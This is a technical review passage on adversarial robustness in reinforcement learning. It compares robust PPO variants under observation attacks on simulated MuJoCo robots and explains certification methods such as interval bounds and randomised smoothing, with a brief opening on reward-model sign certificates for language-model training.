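On a summarisation task with the language model Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO's summaries beat human-written ones in 60.0% of comparisons, against 21.0% for Dr. GRPO. A stronger reward model judged the comparisons, and Ono and colleagues also used its verdicts to choose the settings for every method. With Qwen2.5 1.5B the advantage disappeared, with SignCert-PO at 66.0% and Dr. GRPO at 66.9%. In these experiments they trained the whole reward model, so the assumption of fixed features did not hold exactly. The radius still correlated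 with how often the sign survived changes to the entire model, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

The certificate guarantees that a sign is correct only if the true reward uses the same features and its weights lie within the radius. Even a correct sign does not guarantee that the response's probability moves the right way, because other responses affect the same parameters. For example, suppose a response has probability 0.1 and advantage 1, a similar response has probability 0.4 and advantage $-0.5$, and an unrelated one has probability 0.5 and advantage 0.2. In the linear model of Shang and colleagues, with features of length 1 and an inner product of 0.8 between the two similar responses, the update makes the first response less likely despite its positive advantage.

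After the update, the policy produces different responses with different features and radii, so the certificate does not limit how errors accumulate over training. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty on divergence from the initial policy to a tenth of its usual weight, true quality collapsed with both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO.

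## Controlled tests of robust PPO on simulated robots

Most tests of policy gradient methods against false observations use the same four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. Each robot earns reward mainly by moving forward. The tests measure how much return a trained policy keeps under attack, a quantity that none of the convergence theorems predicts.

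### The shared protocol

Li and colleagues' measurement-error paper and their later *Tension* paper use almost the same set-up. The attacker may change each observed number by up to 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker2d, and 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median result, averaging returns over 50 episodes. They trained agents with most methods for 2 million simulator steps, or 10 million on Ant.

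They then ran six attacks. The random attack adds uniform noise to the observation. The critic attack searches for an observation that leads the agent to an action with a low estimated value. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation that changes the agent's behaviour most, whether or not the change does harm. BARPO trains against an adversary with the same aim, so its PPO version, BAR-PPO, has already trained against a similar attack. The robust Sarsa (RS) attack works like the critic attack, but first learns its own estimate of action values.

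The last two attackers learn by reinforcement learning, with the agent's reward reversed. SA-RL chooses the false observation directly, which on Hopper is 11 numbers at every step. PA-AD chooses only three target torques for Hopper, then takes one gradient step on the observation to push the agent towards them. PA-AD has fewer numbers to learn, but a single gradient step may miss the observation that would produce those torques.

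### Reading a lowest return

The "worst" return in these papers is the lowest of the six averages. Apart from sampling noise, this figure is an upper bound on the agent's true worst-case return, so a low figure is strong evidence that a policy is fragile, but a high one is weaker evidence that it is robust. If one agent scores 1300 and another 1000, a better attack might reduce the first to 500 and leave the second unchanged.

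On Hopper, PA-AD did the most damage to one robust method, SA-RL to another and RS to two more, so leaving out any of these attacks would have made at least one method look more robust.

The papers also report a spread for each return, which measures how much one trained agent's return varies between episodes. Ordinary PPO scores 79 ± 2 on Hopper against SA-RL, so the attacker stops this agent at nearly the same return every time, but a newly trained PPO agent could score outside 77 to 81. BAR-PPO's worst return on Walker2d is 2699 ± 1192, which over 50 episodes gives a standard error of about 170. That error does not include differences between training runs, and a median does not show how large those differences are.

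### The methods and their scores

SA-PPO, from Zhang and colleagues' work on observation adversaries, penalises the largest change in behaviour that a false observation can cause. RADIAL-PPO, which Tuomas Oikarinen and others proposed in 2021, trains on a pessimistic bound on the PPO loss under attack.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, argue that keeping the agent's behaviour steady is not enough. A route that passes close to a bomb is dangerous even if an attacker can only change each step slightly. Their method, WocaR-PPO, therefore trains a second critic to estimate the value of each action under the worst attack:

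$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

The set $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that a false observation at $s'$ could make the policy take. Unlike the CAR operator, this update is a contraction for a fixed deterministic policy, so repeating it converges to the true worst-case value.

WocaR-PPO's code computes bounds on the policy network's output, and these bounds may include actions that no false observation can produce. With an exact critic, its estimate of the worst-case value could therefore be too low but never too high. The actual critic is a neural network whose errors can raise or lower the estimate, so the estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound.

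WocaR-PPO favours actions with a high $\underline{Q}$. It also penalises changes in behaviour, weighting each state by $V(s)-\min_a\underline{Q}(s,a)$. If this difference is 8 in one state and 0.5 in another, the penalty weights the first state 16 times as heavily.

CAR-PPO comes from the measurement-error paper's analysis of PPO as a search for the policy closest to a target. For each recorded action, it finds the false observation that minimises the clipped PPO objective, and gives more weight to samples with worse results. Li and colleagues tried two ways of finding this observation: PGD, which takes plain gradient steps, and SGLD, which adds noise to them.

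Each cell below shows the natural return, then the worst return.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
| SA-PPO | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 | 5367 / 2355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3254 / 993 | 2531 / 426 | 4739 / 1327 | 4358 / 2364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3629 / 1171 | 4226 / 1064 | 4723 / 2270 | 4069 / 1830 |
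| ARPO | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| CAR-PPO, SGLD | 3566 / 1990 | 4622 / 3134 | 4599 / 3888 | 5056 / 3088 |
| CAR-PPO, PGD | 3711 / 1652 | 4755 / 4303 | 5053 / 4860 | 5029 / 3099 |
| BAR-PPO | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

Ordinary PPO performs well on all four robots without an attack, but badly under attack. ARPO's worst returns are much better than PPO's, but its returns without an attack are 32% to 72% lower. On Ant, ARPO loses only about 4% of its return under attack. That percentage can be misleading, because a policy that ignored its observations would lose nothing.

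Under attack, several of the robust methods score little more than 1,000 on Hopper. A robot that simply stood still would score about 1,000, because the standard task gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps.

### Two papers by the same group

In the *Tension* paper, Li and colleagues report that BAR-PPO's worst returns beat the best of three earlier methods (SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO) by 4% on Hopper, 154% on Walker2d, 40% on HalfCheetah and 20% on Ant. The lead over SA-PPO on Hopper is only 54 points, or about 1.3 standard errors. They leave their own CAR-PPO out of the main results table.

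The two papers appear to use the same baseline agents. For PPO and the three earlier methods, all 16 worst returns match, as do 108 of the 112 natural and attacked scores. The other four differ by about 100 points or less. Comparing CAR-PPO and BAR-PPO directly is therefore reasonable.

CAR-PPO has a higher worst return than BAR-PPO on all four robots, whichever way it searches for false observations. With PGD, its worst return is 23% higher on Hopper, 59% on Walker2d, 53% on HalfCheetah and 10% on Ant, and its natural returns are also slightly higher.

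However, most of these results come from the best of several settings. CAR-PPO has a coefficient $\lambda$ that controls how strongly it favours the worst samples. With PGD on Walker2d, the worst return was 1098 at $\lambda=10$, 4303 at $\lambda=100$ and 1362 at $\lambda=1000$. If we use the middle of the three results instead of the reported one, CAR-PPO with PGD still beats BAR-PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant but loses on Hopper and Walker2d. Li and colleagues describe Hopper as relatively insensitive to $\lambda$, although the worst returns there range from 601 to 1990 across all settings.

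These results complicate the landscape explanation, which attributes ARPO's low natural returns to traps that the strongest adversary creates. CAR-PPO uses the same kind of adversary as ARPO, but its natural returns are not low. One difference is that CAR-PPO also trains on clean observations. When Li and colleagues added the clean objective to ARPO, its natural returns rose to 3699 on Hopper, 4206 on Walker2d, 4997 on HalfCheetah and about 5390 on Ant. The change removed most or all of the shortfall without weakening the adversary.

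BAR-PPO's worst returns were still higher than those of this guided version of ARPO, by 19% on Hopper, 8% on Walker2d, 193% on HalfCheetah and 138% on Ant. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to remaining traps. But guided ARPO should also behave much like CAR-PPO with a large $\lambda$, and the type of adversary cannot explain why its worst return on HalfCheetah was only about 1090, compared with 3888 or 4860 for CAR-PPO at $\lambda=1000$.

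The weight on the attacked part of the loss might matter more than what the adversary tries to minimise. CAR-PPO's printed formula divides that part by the batch size, which would make it much weaker if the code does the same. In the two-state process, a low enough weight removes the trap whichever adversary is used. The landscape explanation could therefore still hold if it is modified to emphasise the balance between clean and attacked training.

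### What the ablations vary

Li and colleagues tested the claim that robustness requires a small maximum error by comparing CAR-PPO with versions of PPO that target the average error or a squared error. All of them did well without an attack, but only CAR-PPO withstood strong attacks.

The comparison between CAR-PPO and ordinary PPO probably changes two things at once, so CAR-PPO's success could come from either. In the paper's theory, ordinary PPO already targets the average error, and it never trains on false observations. CAR-PPO adds a search for false observations around each state and gives more weight to the worst samples.

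The weighting is probably not the main cause. Each sample's weight is proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, where $\ell$ is its loss under attack. If two losses differ by 5, the larger one gets 65% more weight at $\lambda=10$, 5% more at $\lambda=100$ and 0.5% more at $\lambda=1000$. The reported PGD results use $\lambda=1000$ on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and 10,000 on Ant. At these values, CAR-PPO nearly minimises the average loss over the sampled states, unless some losses are in the hundreds or thousands. Losses that large are possible because PPO's clipping does not limit the ratio when a bad action becomes more likely. They should be rare once the policy is fairly robust.

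Atari experiments with CAR-DQN, the Q-learning version, separate the effects of the two changes better. On RoadRunner, Li and colleagues kept the search for false observations and changed only the sample weights. Under the PGD attack, the agent scored 48,230 with moderate weighting, 36,760 with equal weights and 24,540 when only the worst sample in each batch counted. A version without the search scored 0. On Pong, Freeway and BankHeist, equal weights lowered the score under attack by at most about 7%. So most of the robustness came from searching around each state, and counting only the worst sample lowered the score on RoadRunner.

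The closest comparison for the adversary's effect is between ARPO and BARPO without the clean objective. BARPO's natural returns were higher than ARPO's by about 75% on Hopper, 104% on Walker2d, 156% on HalfCheetah and 113% on Ant. Its worst returns were higher by 4%, 173%, 209% and 61% respectively. Adding the clean objective raised BARPO's natural returns but lowered its worst returns on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

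Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversary's strength. Unlike BARPO's adversary or a real attacker, ARPO's adversary, as coded, has access to the action the agent sampled. BARPO may do better because its adversary is more realistic, is weaker, or has the objective of changing the agent's behaviour instead of reducing its return.

SA-PPO allows a rough comparison between BAR-PPO and plain regularisation. Both methods search for the altered observation that changes the agent's behaviour most, but SA-PPO penalises that change, while BAR-PPO trains the agent to earn reward under the altered observation. BAR-PPO's worst returns were 171% higher than SA-PPO's on Walker2d and 120% higher on HalfCheetah, but only 20% higher on Ant and 4% on Hopper. Training on the altered observation may therefore be better than penalising the change in behaviour, though the two methods also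 differ in implementation and tuning.

### Estimating worst-case return from ordinary episodes

Training against a learned attacker usually requires extra episodes, and WocaR-PPO needs an extra network. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) proposes Advis, which needs neither. Advis reuses the clean episodes PPO has already collected and estimates what their return would be under attack.

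Advis first computes how far a false observation could move the policy's average action. It then gives each recorded action a worst-case probability $\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t|s_t)$, which is the lowest possible if the action's advantage is positive and the highest possible otherwise. RADIAL-PPO does the same. Importance sampling, a standard way to evaluate one policy using another policy's data, then gives the estimate

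$$\hat J_{\text{wc}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_iR_i,\qquad \rho_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected it. Because the ratios multiply, the estimate accounts for repeated small errors, unlike the penalty in SA-PPO.

Suppose two episodes have returns of 10 and 2, with weights of 0.2 and 0.6. Dividing the weighted sum of the returns by the number of episodes gives 1.6, which is lower than either return. Dividing it by the sum of the weights gives 4. In tests by Andam and colleagues, weighted estimators of this second kind generally produced more robust policies.

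The weights can also become extremely small or large. If every ratio is 0.99, a 1,000-step episode has a weight of about 0.00004. Andam and colleagues therefore estimate returns over shorter windows and gradually increase the permitted error during training. Shorter windows make the estimates steadier but may miss harm that takes longer to appear.

They describe their estimators as unbiased or consistent for worst-case performance. This would require $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ to be a policy, but its probabilities generally do not add up to 1. For example, suppose a robot draws one torque from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can shift the mean by up to 0.5. Torques within 1 of the original mean have a positive advantage and all others a negative one. The worst-case probabilities then add up to about 1.10, because each torque's probability is calculated separately, using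 the shift that hurts the robot most. After 100 such steps, the average weight would be over 14,000 instead of 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this inflation if it is the same everywhere, but the result still does not describe any single permitted adversary.

PPO then adds one of three penalties based on the estimated worst-case return. The first maximises this estimate, the second minimises its squared distance from the clean return, and the third applies only when the estimate is below the clean return. None of the three was best on every robot.

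### Thousands of attackers

The strength of a learned attacker depends on its training settings, such as the learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained 432 versions of PA-AD against each of six defences and listed the strongest 5% for each. The lists overlapped little, so settings that work well against one defence often fail against another. An agent may therefore seem robust only because the experimenter tuned the attack on a different agent.

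The main tests used 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 RS attackers trained against each agent, compared with 30 to 200 in typical earlier work. Each attack was tested over 1,000 episodes and reported as an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. Fully evaluating six methods took about 8,300 CPU-hours per robot.

Their results include SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA, which alternate between training the agent and training an attacker, SA-RL and PA-AD respectively. The scores again list natural return first and worst return second. The last column gives training time on HalfCheetah relative to ordinary PPO.

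| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 | 4903 / 3796 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 | 4054 / 4028 | 2.0 |
| SA-ATLA | 3261 / 869 | 6132 / 222 | 5401 / 343 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 3106 / 615 | 5781 / 1624 | 4294 / 1934 | 3.9 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 | 5666 / −89 | 2.1 |
| Advis | 2600 / 1569 | 4627 / 2155 | 4781 / 4111 | 0.7 |

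Advis has the highest worst return on all three robots, but its lead over RADIAL-PPO on HalfCheetah is only 2%. Its natural return is 27% below SA-PPO's on Hopper and 25% below on Walker2d. Advis also used larger batches and ran five copies of the simulator in parallel, while the other methods ran two. With a similar batch size, it took 1.4 times as long as PPO but less time than any other robust method.

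Andam and colleagues chose each method's final settings using the same attackers that produced its reported scores. This favours methods with more settings to try. Advis had at least 135 combinations, not counting the choice of estimator and penalty, while SA-PPO had at most 72.

They also averaged the returns under the most damaging attackers, to see whether a low minimum was an isolated case. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-PPO when the average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but SA-PPO did better when it covered more. SA-PPO's very low minimum therefore comes from a small group of attackers. If 2% of attackers can do severe damage, a test with 30 randomly chosen attackers has a 55% chance of missing all the severe ones. With 200, the chance falls to about 2%.

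### Which rankings survive

The earlier methods rank quite differently in the later tests by Andam and colleagues. In the tests by Li and colleagues, WocaR-PPO had a higher worst return than SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO on both Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but in the later tests it came last on every robot. Liang and colleagues had reported that WocaR-PPO's worst return on Walker2d was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, but Andam and colleagues measured 185 for WocaR-PPO and 1624 for PA-ATLA. Among SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO, only SA-PPO's first place on Hopper is the same in the tests by Li and colleagues and the later ones.

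The larger number of attackers does not fully explain this, because adding attackers can only lower a given agent's worst return. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's worst return rose from 1443 in the tests by Li and colleagues to 3796, and RADIAL-PPO's rose from 1327 to 4028, so the agents themselves must have been different. Andam and colleagues rewrote every method, used a newer version of the simulated robots and searched for the most robust settings. They also removed penalties that earlier code had borrowed from SA-PPO, which may have weakened WocaR-PPO.

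According to Andam and colleagues, the official WocaR-PPO code omits the weighting of important states and is set for observation errors of 0.01 on every robot, although the attacks allow errors of 0.05 to 0.15. Li and colleagues used this code, so their WocaR-PPO scores probably do not reflect the method as Liang and colleagues described it.

Andam and colleagues also found an error in the SGLD search of the original SA-PPO code, which most later codebases inherited. The code multiplies the search's initial random noise by the step size, which is tiny early in training, so the search hardly moves at that stage. BAR-PPO uses the same kind of search. If its code has this error, the agent trained almost without an adversary at first, which could partly explain why its training went more smoothly than ARPO's.

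Andam and colleagues did not include ARPO, BAR-PPO or CAR-PPO in the larger test, so it is not yet known how they would rank. Comparing CAR-PPO's 4860 on HalfCheetah with Advis's 4111 would be unfair, since Advis was tested against many more attackers.

### How far the scores test the theory

CAR-PPO's HalfCheetah result is the best evidence in these tests that high natural return and high robustness are compatible. The agent earned 5053 without an attack and 4860 under the worst of six attacks. The existence theorem limits attackers to the intrinsic neighbourhood, in which false observations cannot change the best action, but the attackers in this test had no such limit. If the result holds up against better attackers, one policy can do well on both measures even where small observation errors change the best torque.

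Hopper is a harder case, with natural returns reaching about 3700 but no worst return above 1990. Errors of 0.075 may make some postures so ambiguous that no policy could do much better, or training may have failed to find a better policy. Nobody knows the best achievable worst-case return for any of the four robots, so the scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A low score also does not contradict the existence theorem, which covers only the restricted adversary.

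The convergence theorems are even harder to check with these tests. They bound the gradient of the worst-case return, and we cannot tell from a score whether that gradient is small. The tests also cannot measure maximum error, because 50 episodes of 1,000 steps visit at most 50,000 states. Learned attackers help by steering the robot towards states where the policy is weak, but they may still miss the worst state.

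The landscape explanation is easier to test. Li and colleagues have released their CAR-PPO models, so one could continue training the HalfCheetah agent with plain ARPO. If the agent kept its high returns, this would show that a good policy, once found, can survive training against the strongest adversary. Traps or slow learning would then probably explain why ARPO fails from a random start. If the returns fell towards ARPO's 1412 and 1079, the problem would be the loss itself.

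## What can be certified about a trained policy

An attack gives an upper limit on a policy's worst-case return, while a certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no permitted adversary can push the return below it. These proofs apply to the finished policy, so they don't require a theory of how PPO or any other algorithm trained it. The advantage-sign certificates of Ono and colleagues apply instead to a training signal.

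### Certifying each action

One way to certify a policy is to bound the output of its network, as WocaR-PPO does during training. Interval arithmetic starts with the range of values that each observed number could take and calculates the range of each unit's output, layer by layer. The final range contains every output that a permitted observation can produce, but it may be too wide. For example, suppose an observed value of 0.5 may be wrong by 0.1, two units copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as unrelated and gives a range from $-0.2$ to 0.2. Tighter methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input.

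*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes CARRL, a method by Björn Lütjens and others that uses such bounds to pick the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value. If one action's Q-value could be anywhere from 2 to 10 and another's from 5 to 6, CARRL picks the second. The guarantee covers the network's estimate of the value, which may be wrong, not the reward the agent will earn.

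With finitely many actions, the bounds can also prove that the agent's preferred action is the same for every permitted observation. The action certification rate is the share of visited states where this proof succeeds. If it succeeds at every step of an episode in a deterministic environment, the adversary cannot change the return, because the agent takes the same actions and reaches the same states as it would without the adversary. In a random environment, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of the chance events. If 95% of episodes are certified at every step and returns lie between 0 and 10, the adversary can lower the expected return by at most 0.5.

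A single uncertified step invalidates the argument. If 99% of steps are certified, a 1,000-step episode still has about ten that are not, and an attack that changes the action at any of them may lead the agent to states it never visited without the attack. Liang and colleagues make the same objection to per-step certificates. A high rate of certified steps is also not evidence of a good policy, since an agent that always takes the same action has a rate of 100%.

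*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) deals with uncertified steps by searching through the action changes an adversary could cause. Ten steps with two possible actions each give 1,024 sequences, and new states may add more. The search also needs an environment it can replay from any point.

To certify single actions, CROP uses randomised smoothing instead of interval bounds. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the observation and averages the Q-values. Rescale these averages so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the results for the best and second-best actions. No error of Euclidean length up to

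$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

can change the action. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

With $q_1=0.6$ and $q_2=0.5$, the radius is only $0.13\sigma$, and confirming the gap between $q_1$ and $q_2$ takes about 600 noisy copies at 95% confidence for each average. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) replaces each Q-value with the share of noisy copies in which that action is best. If these shares are 95% and 5%, the radius grows to $1.64\sigma$.

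### Why continuous actions are harder

A small observation error nearly always changes a robot's torque a little, so the proof that the action stays the same fails almost everywhere. Interval bounds still give a range for the torque, such as 0.20 to 0.25. But a bound on the return must cover every motion those torques allow. The next state can fall anywhere in a range, which widens the range of possible observations and therefore of torques. If the range of states grows by 5% per step, it is about 131 times as wide after 100 steps.

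When smoothing certifies one action at a time, it also limits the torque to a range without determining its exact value. S-PPO, the PPO version of the method by Sun and colleagues, runs the policy on noisy copies of the observation and uses the median action. An observation error of length $0.5\sigma$ can move this median no further than the 31st or 69th percentile of the actions the policy gives on noisy copies of the true observation.

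### Smoothing a whole episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by certifying the total reward directly, even if individual actions change. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before acting. The adversary adds an error $\epsilon_t$ at each step, subject to a total budget:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|_2^2}\le B.$$

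It may spend the budget whenever it likes and react to everything that has happened so far, including the noise in earlier steps.

Jeremy Cohen and others had proved a similar result for image classifiers in 2019. The noisy versions of an image and of its altered copy follow Gaussian distributions with the same shape and slightly different centres. These distributions overlap heavily, so the classifier must give similar answers on both. In an episode, however, the agent's first action may reveal something about the noise it drew, and the adversary can use that information to choose its second error. The sequence of noisy observations then no longer follows a shifted Gaussian distribution, so the proof for images does not apply.

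Kumar and colleagues first show that an adversary gains nothing by randomising. They then merge its errors, working backwards from the end of the episode. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so in the worst case only the combined length of the last two errors matters, and a single error of that length does as much harm. Repeating this step leaves an adversary that spends its whole budget on one observed number at the first step. If the smoothed agent reaches a given return with probability at least $p$ when there is no adversary, it therefore still does so under attack with probability at least

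$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

For $p=0.95$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.645. With $B/\sigma=1$, subtracting 1 leaves 0.645, and $\Phi(0.645)$ is about 0.74. An agent that succeeds in 95% of episodes without an attack is therefore guaranteed to succeed in at least 74% under any attack within the budget.

No better bound holds for every game. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the agent wins if its first noisy number is below a threshold. An adversary that raises this number by $B$ reduces the probability of winning to exactly the bound.

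The result makes no assumptions about the network or the environment, covers continuous actions, and extends from probabilities to expected return. Suppose an agent can score 0, 100 or 200, and it scores at least 100 in 99% of episodes and 200 in 95%. Its expected return is 194. With $B/\sigma=1$, the two probabilities remain at least 0.91 and 0.74, so the expected return is at least $100\times0.91+100\times0.74=165$.

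More noise reduces $B/\sigma$ but also makes the agent's observations less useful. Suppose doubling $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces an agent's success rate from 95% to 85%. The certified success rate then falls from 74% to 70% for a budget of 0.2, but rises from 36% to 51% for a budget of 0.4.

### The cost of statistical confidence

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the certificate has to use a lower bound estimated from test episodes. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each agent and certified its return with 95% confidence. When returns can take many values, a standard inequality gives lower bounds for all the thresholds at once, but each is about 0.014 below the observed probability. If the only outcomes are success and failure, an exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound.

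| $B/\sigma$ | $p=0.95$ | All 10,000 episodes succeed, bound for many thresholds ($p\ge0.986$) | All 10,000 succeed, exact binomial bound ($p\ge0.9997$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

The last two columns describe the same flawless agent. At $B/\sigma=3$, its certified success rate is 21% or 67%, depending only on the statistical method.

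Rare failures matter just as much. Suppose one policy always returns 150, while another returns 200 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The second has a higher mean return, 180, but with $B/\sigma=1$ its certified return is only 122, compared with 150 for the first, ignoring sampling error.

This may explain a result of Li, Panda and Xiang. They trained agents on an objective that penalises variable returns, $\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$ with negative $\beta$, where $R$ is the return. These agents generally had higher certified returns than ordinarily trained ones, especially for large budgets. Beyond a certain point, a stronger penalty made the policies too cautious and lowered their certified returns.

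### Certified returns next to attacked returns

Kumar and colleagues tested agents on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and on a single round of Pong. In both games, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than what an undefended agent earned under attack. Under attack, the smoothed agent earned far more than its certificate guaranteed, but they could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because each action depends on random noise that the attacker cannot predict.

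Sun and colleagues found that weak attacks had made earlier smoothed agents look more robust than they were. Ordinary PGD reduced the scores of S-DQN, their Q-learning agent, by 24% on average. A version of PGD that takes the smoothing noise into account reduced them by 62%. In Freeway, the score fell from 34.0 to 32.0 under ordinary PGD and to 6.6 under the noise-aware version.

The certificates cover much smaller errors than these attacks can make, so low scores like this do not contradict them. The attacks can change every pixel of an 84-by-84 screen by 0.05, which gives an error of Euclidean length 4.2. With $\sigma=0.1$, a vote of 95% to 5% certifies an action only against errors of length up to 0.16.

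The gap between certified and attacked returns remains in more recent work. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained Q-learning agents to increase the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions. On a version of Cartpole where the agent sees the last five observations, this doubled the certified return at $\sigma=0.4$ for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Agents under attack still scored above the certified returns. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the attacks, which use their budget from the first step instead of saving it for the steps where it would do the most harm.

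Their measurements also show why it helps to certify whole episodes. Over 10,000 Cartpole games per agent, the smallest gap between the two best actions was 0 for ordinary agents and at most 0.0002 for CAMP agents. So even the CAMP agents reached states where a tiny error might change the action. A per-step certificate would probably fail in those states, but a bound on total reward can still hold if the action changes.

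### Small errors at every step

A total budget suits an adversary that acts rarely, but the attacks on simulated robots alter every observation. On Hopper, they may change each of 11 numbers by up to 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps. To cover all these changes, the budget $B$ must be a Euclidean length of $0.075\sqrt{11{,}000}\approx7.9$. To keep $B/\sigma$ at 1, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 7.9 to every number. If the observations are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the noise would be nearly eight times as large as their own variation. With $\sigma=0.25$, $B/\sigma$ is about 31 and the certified probability is practically zero.

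Kumar and colleagues ran into the same problem in full games of Pong, which last until one player scores 21 goals. Their certificate worked for a single round but was useless for full games. The bound allows for a game in which one early error ruins every later reward, but the rounds of Pong are nearly independent. The budget needed to disrupt all of them grows with the square root of their number, while the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

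A certificate also depends on how it measures the size of an error. According to Li, Panda and Xiang, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) optimises a bound on the mean reward directly, which extends the approach beyond Euclidean length to other measures, such as how many observed numbers the adversary changes.

### Policies trained with PPO

Most of these certificates concern Q-learning agents with a few discrete actions, and PPO agents bring further difficulties. The certificate applies only to an agent that actually adds the noise, and many policies cannot tolerate it. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) compares a PPO baseline with other ways of training agents to find routes. Smoothing with $\sigma=0.10$ reduced the attack-free success rate of all of them to about 65%. The paper therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed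 policy, which has no guarantee, and uses the certificate only to check how smoothly the policy behaves.

Training with the noise can avoid much of this loss. S-PPO does this by using its smoothed policy to collect data and to compute the PPO loss. Under the strongest attack that Sun and colleagues tried, its measured reward was 1.58 times that of the best earlier robust PPO agents without smoothing, but this ratio is not certified.

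*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) certifies three PPO controllers with continuous actions for a simulated robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The training algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, adds a penalty for safety violations. The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the robot incurs no safety cost before it reaches its first goal or 500 steps have passed. However, in most of the certified successes, the robot stayed safe for all 500 steps without reaching the goal. An earlier version of the test, which required the robot to reach the goal before incurring any safety cost, could not certify even a 50% success rate.

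In this method, the controller proposes random actions around a centre, and the adversary may shift that centre by a total of 0.02 in ℓ2 norm over the episode, or about 0.0009 per step if spread evenly over 500 steps. Protecting against false observations would also require a bound on how far they can move the centre, which interval bounds on the policy network could provide. Combining these bounds with the method might allow certification of continuous control without following every possible motion, but only if observation errors barely change the proposed actions.

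### From one policy to the best policy

A certified return for one policy is also a lower bound on the best worst-case return any policy can achieve against the same adversaries. If a smoothed Cartpole agent has a certified return of 165 and the maximum score is 200, the best worst-case return is between 165 and 200. The certificate does not show whether any policy has a worst-case return above 165. The existence theorem of Li and colleagues does not settle this either, because it limits the adversary to errors that leave the optimal action unchanged, not to a total budget.

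The certificate applies only to the policy that was tested. Training a second agent by the same method with a new random seed gives a different policy, which needs its own 10,000 test episodes. The certificate also does not show whether PPO would find a better policy.
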